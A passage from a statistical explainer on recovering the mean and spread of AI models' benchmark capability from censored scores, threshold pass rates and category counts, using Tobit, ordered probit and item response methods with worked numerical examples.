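An analyst who leaves V out treats all 138 failures as if they had scored exactly 49.9. After one step, the variance falls to 66.5 and the standard deviation to 8.2. The error grows with each step because a smaller σ moves the expected score of a failure closer to the threshold, which raises the mean and so lowers the next estimate of σ. The procedure converges to a mean of 57.9 and a standard deviation of 6.4.

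An analyst can also include V while fitting and lose it afterwards. Cao and Kato's algorithm includes the term, but they then fill in each undetected concentration with its expected value and calculate correlations from the completed table. This leaves out the scatter of the real values around the expected ones. Someone who calculated the standard deviation of a downloaded table of filled-in AI scores would have the same problem.

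With exact scores for the passes and a count of the failures, having to estimate σ raises the standard error of the mean from 0.87 to 1.20 points. The estimate of σ has a standard error of about 1.0.

Labels alone are not enough to estimate σ. *Scalable Variable Selection and Model Averaging for Latent Regression Models* (2025) proves a related result, that a Bayesian Tobit model with almost no prior information has a valid posterior distribution only if at least two observations are uncensored. A second threshold can replace the exact scores, as the next section explains.

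### What the shortcuts cost

The table compares the methods on the same 200 models. The last column is the standard error an analyst would report if they trusted the method.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 exact scores | 55.0 | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Censored likelihood, σ estimated | 55.0 | 10.0 | 1.20 |
| EM without V | 57.9 | 6.4 | 0.45 |
| Failures set to 60 | 62.0 | 4.1 | 0.29 |
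| Failures dropped | 66.4 | 5.2 | 0.66 |

Setting the failures to 60 is the most misleading about precision, because it gives a smaller standard error than the complete data would, while its mean is wrong by 24 of those standard errors. A lower number doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the number chosen. For example, setting the failures to 30, halfway between zero and the threshold, would give a mean of 41.3.

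*Tobit Exponential Smoothing, towards an enhanced demand planning* (Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado, 2024) measured this error in demand forecasting. A shop's sales records understate demand whenever it runs out of stock, because recorded sales can't exceed the stock available. The paper simulated 10,000 series of demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and compared an ordinary forecasting method with a Tobit version of it.

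| Cap | Error in the mean, ordinary | Error in the mean, Tobit | Error in the standard deviation, ordinary | Error in the standard deviation, Tobit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −1.6 | 0.1 | −2.6 | 0.1 |
| 100 | −7.9 | 0.0 | −8.3 | −0.1 |
| 90 | −13.9 | −0.1 | −11.8 | −0.1 |

The cap of 90 mirrors the threshold in the running example, because both are half a standard deviation from the mean and hide 69% of the values. The ordinary method's error of 13.9 is 0.7 standard deviations, the same as the 7-point error from setting failed models' scores to 60. But the simulated demand was normally distributed, so these results only show how well the Tobit method performs when its main assumption is true.

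Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) make a tougher comparison in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*. They fine-tuned a small language model to predict numbers from incomplete labels, without assuming a normal distribution. In their simulation, the true distribution had two peaks. Each of the 8,000 training labels gave the exact value, the interval it was rounded to, or only which side of a random threshold it fell on.

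They compared three ways to train on these labels. The first used the total probability of all values compatible with the label, as the censored likelihood does. The second discarded the incomplete labels. The third replaced each incomplete label with one number, either the midpoint of its interval or a value next to its bound. The table shows the squared gap between the predicted and true cumulative distributions, summed over the whole range and multiplied by 1,000.

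| Share of exact labels | Likelihood | Discarding | Substituting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 15.9 | 29.2 |
| None | 6.8 | Not possible | 34.1 |

With all labels exact, the error was 3.8. Using the likelihood with no exact labels came closer to that error than discarding the inexact labels did when 10% of the labels were exact.

Here substituting did worse than discarding, whereas in the running example it does better (62.0 against 66.4). The results differ because Yan and colleagues chose at random which labels to keep exact, so those labels were representative. A publisher who gives exact scores only for passes leaves the analyst with an unrepresentative set.

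Their results on real data were more mixed. They used 14,850 laboratory measurements of how strongly compounds block a channel in heart cells, and 29.8% of the training labels were bounds. They scored each method by the average negative log-probability it gave to the test labels, where lower is better. The likelihood scored 4.68, substituting 4.96 and discarding 5.08. On the exact test labels alone, discarding scored slightly better than the likelihood (6.79 against 6.86). The true values behind the bounds in the test set are unknown, so the overall score partly measures how well each method predicts bounds.

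A third experiment avoids this problem. Yan and colleagues took programs with known running times and used artificial time limits to hide 45.2% of the training values, but kept every test value exact. The prediction error on a logarithmic scale was 0.088 for the likelihood, 0.098 for discarding the hidden values and 0.121 for substituting for them.

Most comparisons rest on only three training runs. Yan and colleagues also used the interval likelihood to choose which saved version of each model to test, which may have favoured the method trained on that likelihood. They set the thresholds and time limits independently of the outcomes, so their results do not apply to a developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the score.

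### The precision lost to labels

If the publisher releases only pass/fail labels and σ is known to be 10, the 31% pass rate directly gives a mean of 60 − 10 × 0.496 = 55.0.

The standard error takes two steps. With 200 models, the pass rate has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Around a mean of 55, each extra point on the mean raises the pass rate by 3.5 percentage points. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.93 points. In general:

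standard error = (σ/√n) × √(Φ(a) × (1 − Φ(a))) / φ(a)

| Threshold | Expected passes | Standard error with labels | Number of exact scores with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 100 | 0.89 | 127 |
| 60 | 62 | 0.93 | 116 |
| 75 | 4 or 5 | 1.95 | 26 |

Exact scores for all 200 models would give 0.71 at any threshold. Using labels instead of exact scores loses little information when the threshold is near the group mean, but much more when almost every model gets the same label.

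With the threshold at 75, the estimate depends on whether a handful of models pass. Two passes would imply a mean of 51.7, and eight would imply 57.5. If no model passes, which has a 1% chance of happening, the likelihood keeps rising as μ falls. The data then give a 95% upper limit of 53.3 on the mean but no best estimate. Danger thresholds usually present this problem because developers set them well above what most models can do, so a long list of clearances may provide little information about the average capability of the models on it.

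If σ is known, adding exact scores for the 62 passes lowers the standard error only from 0.93 to 0.87. The exact scores help mainly by making it possible to estimate σ from the data.

Tian, Hanfelt and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of regressions with multivariate responses for discovering subtypes in Alzheimer's biomarkers*, note that EM does not produce standard errors automatically, and that resampling the data is a reliable but slow way to get them. In a problem with one unknown, we can instead calculate the standard error from how fast EM converges. Close to the solution, the share of the error that remains after each step equals the share of information lost because some scores are hidden. In the running example with exact passes, this share is 34%, so the standard error rises from 0.71 with every score visible to 0.71/√(1 − 0.34) = 0.87.

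### The score of one model that passed

The same formulas produce the 66.4 given earlier as the best guess for a single model that passed at 60:

μ + σ × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)) = 55 + 10 × 1.14 = 66.4

The standard deviation around this value is 5.2. The possible scores are concentrated just above the threshold, and half of the passing models score below 65.2. Only more information about the model itself, such as a result at a higher threshold, would narrow this range.

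The estimate of 6.4 points above the threshold depends on the assumed comparison group. With the same standard deviation, the model's expected score would be 64.4 if the group's mean were 45 and 72.9 if it were 70. The choice of group is a judgement, and one analyst could reasonably compare the model with all models while another compares it only with those released in the same year.

### When the assumptions fail

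When only the passes have exact scores, the estimate relies on the normal assumption for the distribution of scores below the threshold. If the 138 failures actually averaged 40 instead of 49.9, for example, the true mean would be 48.2, but the censored likelihood would still give an estimate of 55.0.

Labels also depend on the shape of the distribution, especially at extreme thresholds. The table shows the mean that a normal, a logistic and an exponential distribution each imply for the same pass rate, with the standard deviation fixed at 10. The logistic is symmetric like the normal but has heavier tails, and the exponential has a sharp lower limit and a long upper tail.

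| Shape | 31% pass at 60 | 2.28% pass at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Logistic | 55.6 | 54.3 |
| Exponential | 58.3 | 47.2 |

The answers differ by about 3 points at 60, which is more than three standard errors, and by almost 8 points at 75. More labels would not reduce either difference.

Exact scores for the passes allow a partial check of the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Under that assumption, μ and σ can be calculated from the pass rate and the average passing score, and they imply a standard deviation of 5.2 among the passing scores. If the actual standard deviation were 8, the normal distribution would be a poor fit. But a good match would support the assumption only for scores above 60.

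If the group seems to contain several clusters, the analyst can fit a separate censored regression to each. Tian and colleagues did this for three proteins in the spinal fluid of more than 3,000 people, about 15% of whom had at least one value beyond the limits of the test. Their EM algorithm estimates both the hidden values and which cluster each person belongs to. It could also separate small models from large ones, but a cluster entirely below the threshold would have no exact scores to locate it.

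The Tobit model also assumes that σ is the same for all models. Suppose newer and older models both average 55, but the newer ones have a standard deviation of 5 and the older ones 15. About 16% of the newer models and 37% of the older ones will pass a threshold of 60. An analyst who assumes a standard deviation of 10 for both will estimate averages of 50.0 for the newer models and 56.7 for the older ones, and will report a decline that did not happen. In ordinary regression with complete data, unequal variance makes only the standard errors wrong, but with censored data it also biases the estimates.

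### Testing the Tobit model

Statisticians have developed formal tests for some of these problems. *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent one. The test starts by computing a residual for each observation. For an exact score, the residual is the score minus its prediction. For a failure, it is the expected value of that difference given that the model failed. In the running example, the residuals average +11.4 for passes and −5.1 for failures.

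If the model is right, the residuals should average zero at every level of the predicted score. To test this, Li and colleagues sort the observations by predicted score, keep a running total of the residuals and record how far the total moves from zero. They compare this distance with what chance would produce, using 1,000 simulated running totals.

The test needs covariates, so an analyst who has only a pass rate can't use it. When the group mean is the only thing to estimate, every model has the same predicted score, and fitting has already made the residuals add up to zero (62 × 11.4 and 138 × 5.1 are equal apart from rounding).

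In simulations with two covariates and 200 observations, the test wrongly rejected a correct regression model in 5.6% of runs, close to the intended 5%. When Li and colleagues added a mild curve to the true relationship, the test rejected the straight-line model in 34.6% of runs. When the curve was three times as strong, it rejected the model in 97.2%. With 100 observations, these rates fell to 15.2% for the mild curve and 73.7% for the stronger one. A group of 200 AI models is therefore large enough for the test to reveal a badly wrong regression model, but it will often miss a moderately wrong one.

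Some older tests did much worse in the same study. One rejected a correct model in 99.5% of runs with eight covariates and 200 observations. The developers of the new test made these comparisons, but the results are still a reason to check how a test behaves on simulated data of the same size as the real dataset before relying on it.

The new test also misses some kinds of misfit. If the predicted score depends only on release date, a misfit related to an attribute independent of release date will cancel out in the running total. Li and colleagues stress that passing the test does not prove that the Tobit model is correct.

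### Powell's median-based alternative

The economist James Powell proposed a different solution in 1984, known as *censored least absolute deviations*. It relies on a simple property of medians. If every score below 60 is recorded as 60, the mean of the records changes, but the median stays the same as long as it is above 60. With covariates, the method chooses b₀ and b₁ to minimise:

sum of |recorded score − max(60, b₀ + b₁x)|

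The method requires only that the line b₀ + b₁x gives the correct median score at each value of x. The scores need not be normally distributed, and their spread may differ between newer and older models.

However, the method needs many observations above the threshold. In the running example, 69% of the models failed, so the median model failed and the method can show only that the median score is below 60. Splitting the models by age does not help, because the newer half's median is right at the threshold and the older half's is below it.

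If the publisher had used a threshold of 50 and released exact scores for the 138 models above it, an analyst could find the median of all 200 models directly. It would be 55 even if all 62 failures had scored zero. Its standard error would be about 0.89 points, modestly larger than the 0.74 for the censored likelihood with σ known, but the estimate would not require the normal assumption. However, the median can differ from the mean if the distribution is asymmetric, so an analyst who needs the mean must still assume something about the failures.

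Powell later extended the method to other percentiles, which makes it useful even at a threshold of 60. We can tell from the 62 published scores that the top fifth of the group begins at about 63.4, whatever the other 138 models scored.

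## Using several thresholds to recover the mean and the spread

A pass rate at one threshold shows how many standard deviations lie between the threshold and the group mean, but not how many points. Adding the pass rate at a second threshold on the same test lets an analyst estimate both the mean and the standard deviation without seeing any exact scores.

### Groups that look alike at one threshold

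The three groups below all have the running example's 31% pass rate at a threshold of 60, but the first has a higher mean and a smaller spread than the others.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Pass rate at 60 | Pass rate at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.5 | 5 | 31% | 93% |
| 55 | 10 | 31% | 69% |
| 50 | 20 | 31% | 50% |

A second threshold also helps an analyst tell a change in spread from a change in ability. If the standard deviation in the running example grew from 10 to 15 while the mean stayed at 55, the pass rate at 60 would rise from 31% to 37%, but the pass rate at 50 would fall from 69% to 63%. The fall at 50 would show that the group had spread out and not simply improved.

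### Solving for the mean and the spread

In the running example, 138 of the 200 models score above 50 and 62 score above 60. If scores are normally distributed, these shares of 69% and 31% give two equations:

(50 − μ)/σ = −0.496

(60 − μ)/σ = 0.496

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 10/σ = 0.992, so σ is 10.1. Substituting this into either equation gives a mean of 55.0. The estimated σ is slightly above the true value of 10 only because the counts are whole numbers.

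With 200 models, the standard error of the mean is 0.79 points, compared with 0.71 if every score were known exactly. An analyst with exact scores for the 62 passes and only a count of the failures would get a standard error of 1.20 points. The lower threshold improves the estimate of the mean more than exact scores for the passes do, because it gives information about the weaker models. The standard deviation is harder to estimate, with a standard error of 0.98 points, about twice what a full set of exact scores would give.

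These figures depend on where the thresholds are. With thresholds at 70 and 75, only about 13 models would pass the lower one and 4 or 5 the higher one. The standard error of the mean would rise to about 5.3 points, so a second danger threshold would help little.

Two thresholds also don't determine the shape of the distribution. The table shows the three shapes from the previous section, each fitted to the same pass rates of 69% and 31%.

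| Shape | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected number above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55.0 | 10.1 | 14 |
| Logistic | 55.0 | 11.3 | 17 |
| Exponential | 57.9 | 12.5 | 28 |

Each shape fits the two pass rates exactly, so the two rates give no reason to prefer one. A third threshold at 70 would help to distinguish the exponential from the normal. It would rarely distinguish the logistic from the normal, because the number of models scoring above 70 varies by three or four through chance alone.

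### The ordered probit model

Education researchers have the same problem on a larger scale, because US states often publish only how many pupils in each school fell into categories such as "basic", "proficient" and "advanced". In *Using Heteroskedastic Ordered Probit Models to Recover Moments of Continuous Test Score*, Reardon, Shear and colleagues (2016) estimated the mean and standard deviation of each school's scores from these counts.

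An *ordered probit model* assumes that a normally distributed latent score lies behind the categories. The boundaries between categories are called *cutpoints*. The model is *heteroskedastic* if each group may have its own standard deviation. For group g, the probability of falling into category k, between cutpoints c(k−1) and c(k), is:

π(g,k) = Φ((c(k) − μ(g))/σ(g)) − Φ((c(k−1) − μ(g))/σ(g))

The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. If n(g,k) is the number of members of group g in category k, the log-likelihood is:

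log L = constant + [sum over all groups and categories of n(g,k) × log π(g,k)]

This is the likelihood for interval-censored scores, except that the analyst can also estimate the cutpoints if they are unknown. All groups must share the same cutpoints. If a developer raised its bar for "high" between two generations of models, the change would wrongly appear in the estimates as a decline in the newer models.

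If the cutpoints are unknown, the scale is undetermined. Adding 10 to every mean and cutpoint leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does doubling every mean, standard deviation and cutpoint. The analyst therefore has to fix two numbers, for example by setting the first two cutpoints to 0 and 1.

In the earlier example of 200 models, the newer half has a mean score of 60 and the older half has a mean of 50, both with a standard deviation of 8.7. If the publisher labels scores below 50 "low", scores from 50 to 60 "medium" and scores above 60 "high", but doesn't reveal these cutpoints, readers see that the newer half is 12.5% low, 37.5% medium and 50% high, and that the older half is 50% low, 37.5% medium and 12.5% high. If we set the cutpoints to 0 and 1, the newer half has a mean of 1, the older half has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.87.

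To make such results comparable, Reardon and colleagues convert them to a scale on which the whole population has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean here is 0.5. The overall variance is the variance between the halves plus the variance within them, 0.25 + 0.87², or about 1. Subtracting 0.5 from each mean and dividing by the overall standard deviation puts the newer half at +0.5 and the older half at −0.5. These values would be the same if the analyst had set the cutpoints to 0 and 100. A reader who later learned that the cutpoints were 50 and 60 could convert the means back to 60 and 50.

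With two categories, each group has only one pass rate, which is not enough to estimate both its mean and its spread. Three categories provide just enough information to estimate both, and a fourth provides extra information for testing the fit.

When the cutpoints are unknown, the normality assumption requires only that a single order-preserving transformation would make every group's scores normal, even if the original scores are not. Reardon and colleagues call such distributions "respectively normal". The estimated means and standard deviations are then on the transformed scale. To get them in the test's own points, the analyst must know at least two cutpoints and assume that the original scores are normal within each group.

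### Tests on simulated scores

Reardon and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They built four populations of 100 groups each. Differences between group means accounted for 5% or 20% of the total variance, and the groups' standard deviations were either equal or moderately different. They drew 25, 50, 100 or 400 scores from each group.

They then sorted the scores into categories using four sets of cutpoints:

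- middle: the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the population
- wide: the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles
- skewed: the 5th, 30th and 55th percentiles
- many: the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles

They repeated each of the 64 combinations 1,000 times. The estimated means had almost no bias. Even in the least favourable conditions, with 25 scores per group, the bias for a single group was nearly always below 0.05 population standard deviations.

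The typical error in a group mean (the root mean squared error) was 0.225 population standard deviations with 25 scores, 0.107 with 100 and 0.053 with 400. Exact scores would have given about 0.187, 0.094 and 0.047. Reducing the scores to categories therefore made the error an eighth to a fifth larger, similar to the 12% loss of precision in the running example.

Standard deviations were harder to recover. The table shows the typical error when the groups' true standard deviations differed and differences between group means accounted for 20% of the variance. The average true standard deviation was about 0.89. The last column comes from a simpler model that assumes the same standard deviation for every group.

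| Scores per group | Middle cutpoints | Skewed cutpoints | Wide cutpoints | Equal spread assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.209 | 0.280 | 0.250 | 0.136 |
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.136 |
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.121 | 0.096 | 0.136 |
| 400 | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.136 |

With 25 scores per group, assuming equal spread gave more accurate results than estimating each group's spread separately, even though the assumption was false. But the error from that assumption does not shrink with more data, and separate estimates were more accurate with 100 or more scores per group.

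### Tests on real scores

The simulated scores were generated to be normal, so Reardon and colleagues also used 18 real datasets for which they had the pupils' full scores. Eight came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US-wide test, with the 50 states as groups and a median of about 3,050 pupils per state. Ten came from one state's maths and reading tests, with between 428 and 1,244 schools as groups and a median of 70 to 194 pupils per school.

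The researchers sorted the pupils into the four official categories, fitted the model to the counts, and correlated its estimates with those from the full scores.

| Data | Average correlation for means | Lowest | Average correlation for standard deviations | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, national test | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.851 | 0.738 |
| Schools, state tests | 0.973 | 0.941 | 0.779 | 0.667 |

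A correlation below 1 could mean either that the scores were not respectively normal or that four categories held too little information. To find out which, Reardon and colleagues sorted the same scores into 20 categories and compared the resulting estimates with those from the full scores, transformed to be as close to normal as possible. The correlations for standard deviations rose to 0.995 and 0.987. Most of the earlier shortfall therefore came from using only four categories, and the normality assumption was reasonable for these tests.

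The state tests also show how much the cutpoints matter. The correlations averaged 0.99 for school means and 0.86 for standard deviations in maths, compared with 0.96 and 0.70 in reading. The reading cutpoints were much lower. In grade 8, about half the pupils were in the top category and only 1% were in the bottom one.

Correlation is a lenient test of absolute scores because it can be 1 even if every estimated mean is five points too high. The datasets support using the method to compare groups, but they do not show how accurately it recovers a mean in points.

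### When groups are small

A small group may have no members in some categories. If every member is in the top category, the mean has no finite estimate, just as when every model fails a single threshold. Software then has to assign a value by rule. The package that Lockwood describes in *MLE and Bayesian Estimation of Heteroskedastic Ordered Probit (HETOP) Model* gives such a group the highest mean among the other groups. If a group has members in fewer than three categories, the package gives it the average spread of the other groups, calculated on a logarithmic scale.

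Shear and Reardon (2019), in *Using Pooled Heteroskedastic Ordered Probit Models to Improve Small-Sample Estimates of Latent*, used a different rule that moves a small part of the count into the empty categories. In the running example, a developer with five models, all above 60, would get an estimated mean of about 93 and a standard deviation of about 27. Both estimates come almost entirely from the adjustment.

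A better approach is to use information from elsewhere. Reardon and colleagues estimated one shared standard deviation for the small groups and a separate one for each large group. When the groups' true spreads varied about as much as those of real schools, sharing worked best for groups under a size limit of 50 to 150 members, depending on the cutpoints.

Shear and Reardon instead combined several tests of the same group. Their *pooled model* estimates a separate mean for each school in each grade but only one spread per school, apart from a scaling factor for each grade. In simulations with 25 groups and a constant spread, pooling p grades cut the sampling variance of the estimated standard deviation to roughly 1/p of its single-grade value. Pooling six grades therefore reduces the typical sampling error by a factor of about 2.4.

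This works better than sharing a spread across schools if spreads vary more between schools than within them. Shear and Reardon examined 620,588 estimated standard deviations from 9,266 school districts in 40 states. About 65% of the variation was between districts, and the rest was within districts across grades and years. On that basis, they expected errors of about 14% in English and 17% in maths from using one spread for all districts, compared with 8% and 10% from using a separate constant spread for each district. Letting each district's spread follow a trend would lower the errors only to 7% and 9%.

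A Bayesian model uses information from other groups to estimate each group's mean as well as its spread. In *Flexible Bayesian Models for Inferences From Coarsened, Group-Level Achievement Data*, Lockwood, Castellano and Shear predict each group's mean and spread from its other characteristics and combine the prediction with the group's own counts. The less data a group has, the more weight the prediction gets.

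For example, suppose developers' means vary around 55 with a standard deviation of 4, and the counts for one developer's five models give an estimated mean of 64 with a standard error of 5. The weight on the developer's own data is 4²/(4² + 5²) = 0.39. The combined estimate is 55 + 0.39 × 9 = 58.5, with a standard error of 3.1 instead of 5.

However, these estimates are biased, so an unusually strong developer with few models will look more ordinary than it is. Reardon and colleagues consider such estimates unsuitable as descriptive statistics or as outcomes in a later regression, though they may be preferable as predictors. The analyst also has to choose or estimate the distribution of the group means, and in AI there may be only a handful of developers to estimate it from.

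### What carries over to AI evaluations

The two equations apply to AI models as well as to pupils, provided both thresholds are on the same test and the counts include every tested model. The school results suggest that analysts should trust estimated means more than estimated spreads, and prefer thresholds that divide the group fairly evenly.

Groups of AI models are smaller than groups of pupils. A school may have 100 pupils in a grade, whereas a developer may release five models in a year. If those five models were drawn at random from the distribution in the running example, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the three categories was empty. With three models, the chance would be 78%. Grouping models by release year instead of by developer gives larger groups but prevents comparisons between developers.

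The likelihood treats the AI models in a group as independent, but many are variants of one another, so even a large group may contain less information than its size suggests. If 40 models belong to ten families of four, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.8, the group mean is only about as precise as it would be with 12 independent models.

All pupils in a school dataset also sit the same test, whereas published AI thresholds often belong to different tests. Suppose that 69% of models score at least 50 on test A and 31% score at least 60 on test B. An analyst who treats both thresholds as cutpoints on one scale will calculate a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10.1. But if test B is 5 points harder for every model, a score of 60 on it corresponds to 65 on test A, and the correct mean and standard deviation on test A's scale are 57.5 and 15.1. The analyst cannot work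 out the difference in difficulty from the two pass rates and needs models that took both tests, as the next section explains.

The pooled model allows tests to have different cutpoints, but it does not solve this problem because it shares only the spread across tests and estimates a separate mean for each. Shear and Reardon also recommend more caution when pooling across subjects than across years. A group of AI models that varies little in programming could vary a great deal in biology.

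Measurement error inflates the estimated spread too. Reardon and colleagues' estimates describe the scores pupils obtained, which include error. If the 200 models' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and their test results contained an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard deviation estimated from two thresholds would be about 10.4.

### Hiding known scores to check the method

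A reader can test the method on AI data by repeating what Reardon and colleagues did with school scores:

1. Choose a benchmark with exact scores for at least 100 models on the same version of the test. Calculate the true mean and standard deviation and set them aside.
2. Choose several pairs of thresholds, some near the middle of the scores and some far above it.
3. For each pair, count the models in the three categories and discard the scores.
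4. Estimate the mean and standard deviation from the counts, using the two equations for one group or an ordered probit model for several.
5. Subtract the true values from the estimates and record the errors in points, since a correlation would hide a constant error.
6. Repeat the exercise on random subsets of 10, 25 and 50 models.
7. Repeat it on simulated normal scores with the same mean and standard deviation.

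The last step shows how much error to expect if the scores are normally distributed. For 200 such scores with a standard deviation of 10 and thresholds 5 points either side of the mean, the estimated mean should be within about 0.7 points of the models' actual average in 95% of trials, and the estimated standard deviation should be within about 1.6 points of the actual one equally often. Much larger errors on the real scores would suggest that their distribution is not normal.

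*Estimation of Group Means and SDs from Binned Count Data*, by von Hippel, Hunter and Lockwood, describes a software package for this called binest. It includes the ordered probit model and a faster method that the paper reports is at least as accurate on real data. The package also contains category counts and average scores for Texas school districts, which a reader can use for practice before turning to AI benchmarks. Lockwood's older package is no longer in the main repository for the R programming language. *Package {binest}*, by the same three authors, reports that the repository archived it in March 2025 because email to its maintainer was undeliverable.

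Trying several pairs of thresholds matters because an analyst with only one pair can get a wrong estimate and have no way of noticing. Two equations with two unknowns always fit perfectly. Suppose a benchmark's models form two equal clusters, small models averaging 45 and large ones averaging 65, each with a standard deviation of 5. The whole group then has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 11.2. Thresholds at 50 and 60 fall between the clusters, where few models score. About 58% of models pass the lower threshold and 42% pass the higher one, so the equations give the correct mean but a standard deviation of 25.2. Thresholds at 40 and 70 give a standard deviation of 10.6, close to the true value.

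## Combining results from different tests into one capability estimate

An analyst can compare the difficulty of two tests using models that took both, but not from each test's pass rate alone. If those models average 5 points lower on test B than on test A, the analyst can treat a threshold of 60 on B as a threshold of 65 on A. *Item response models* extend this idea to any number of models and tests, and estimate ability and difficulty on one scale.

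### Each task as a threshold

Suppose that a model's performance on each attempt at a task equals its ability θ plus a random disturbance, and that the model solves the task whenever the total reaches the task's difficulty b. A success is then a pass at b, and a failure is a result below b. If the disturbance follows a logistic distribution, the chance of success is:

P(success) = logistic(a × (θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

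A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The *discrimination* a is larger when the disturbance is smaller. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1, and 95% if a is 3.

The analyst knows neither the abilities nor the difficulties in advance, and estimates both together by maximising the likelihood. The likelihood is the product of P for every success and 1 − P for every failure.

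*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that the share of models that fail a task is a poor measure of its difficulty, because it also depends on how capable the tested models are. If models with an ability of 1 succeed on half of their attempts at one task, and models with an ability of 3 succeed on half of their attempts at another, the failure rates are equal but the difficulties are 1 and 3.

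Some tasks have no finite estimate of difficulty or discrimination. If every model solves a task, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difficulty falls, just as it does for a group mean when no model passes a threshold. If every model above some ability solves a task and every model below it fails, the estimated discrimination grows without limit. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) warns that both problems are more likely when few models took the test. A prior or a penalty makes the estimates finite, but it then largely determines their values.

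The model also assumes that results on different tasks are independent once ability and difficulty are accounted for. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption can be more doubtful for some AI benchmarks. For example, if an AI model can't install a software library that ten tasks need, its ten failures amount to one observation.

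### The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response models need to know which tasks each model solved, and many benchmarks release only average scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore fitted a similar curve to whole benchmarks:

score = logistic(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope α is high if a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because scores then rise from near 0 to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. The research organisation Epoch AI carried out the study with researchers from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with continuously updated data and a different scale.

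The study covers 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because a model with few scores does little to connect the tests.

Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores, plus a penalty on large parameter values. As with the ordered probit model, the scale is arbitrary, so they fixed it by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Anchoring the scale to other benchmarks changed the estimates very little.

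On this scale, Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40, the original GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues refitted the curve 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random, 95% of the estimated rates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

The mean squared error of the fit was 0.0098, so predicted scores typically miss by about 10 percentage points. Part of this error arises because Epoch AI took most of the benchmarks from outside sources that did not test all models in the same way. Another problem is that the fit uses averages, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice without adding new information.

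Ho and colleagues think the study probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models had done well on them, so most scores were on the flat lower end of the curve, where very different parameters predict almost the same score. Suppose a model with a capability of 2 scores 1%. The table shows three combinations of slope and difficulty that fit this score exactly, and what each predicts for a better model.

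| Slope | Difficulty | Predicted score of a model with a capability of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 6.9% |

The predictions differ by about 5 points, which is less than the typical error, so we would learn little about the difficulty from a second low score. This explains why the estimates are uncertain. The researchers also judge them to be too high, but did not test this. The curve is just as flat at the top, where models have solved almost everything.

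### Adding a threshold-only report

Every entry in the study is an exact score, and the fitting method has no term for a result known only as a bound. Such a term is easy to add, because minimising squared errors is the same as maximising a likelihood with normally distributed errors. If s is the published score, p is the predicted score and τ is the standard deviation of the error, the negative log-likelihood of an exact score is (s − p)² / 2τ² plus a constant. Multiplying by 2τ² leaves the squared error. The probability of a bound needs the same multiplication:

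- exact score s: (s − p)²
- score of at least c: −2τ² × log Φ((p − c)/τ)
- score of at most c: −2τ² × log Φ((c − p)/τ)

The analyst adds these terms over all reports, along with the usual penalty, and minimises the total. The formulas treat τ as known, and the typical miss of 10 points suggests 0.1. An analyst who also wants to estimate τ needs the full likelihood, because the constant depends on τ.

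The next table shows what a report of "at least 80%" adds to the total when τ is 0.1. The last column shows the result if the analyst enters 80% as an exact score.

| Predicted score | Entered as a bound | Entered as exactly 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| 70% | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| 80% | 0.014 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 95% | 0.001 | 0.023 |

If a published pass is treated as a lower bound on the model's score, it affects the capability estimate less and less as the predicted score rises above the threshold. Treating the threshold as the exact score pulls the estimate back towards it, so a very capable model would look weaker because its developer published a pass.

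Two bounds on different tests can enclose a model's capability. Suppose that both tests have a slope of 1, and that a model scores at least 80% on a test of difficulty 0 and at most 20% on a test of difficulty 4. Solving the curve for C gives:

C ≥ 0 + ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

C ≤ 4 + ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.61

A test with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0 has the same parameters as the study's WinoGrande anchor, so this interval is on the study's scale. It runs from Claude 2.0 almost to GPT-5, about two years of frontier progress.

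Measurement error makes the interval even wider. If τ is 0.1 and all capabilities were equally plausible beforehand, there is a 95% probability that the model's capability is between about 0.8 and 3.2. The probability that it is within the original interval, from 1.39 to 2.61, is only 64%.

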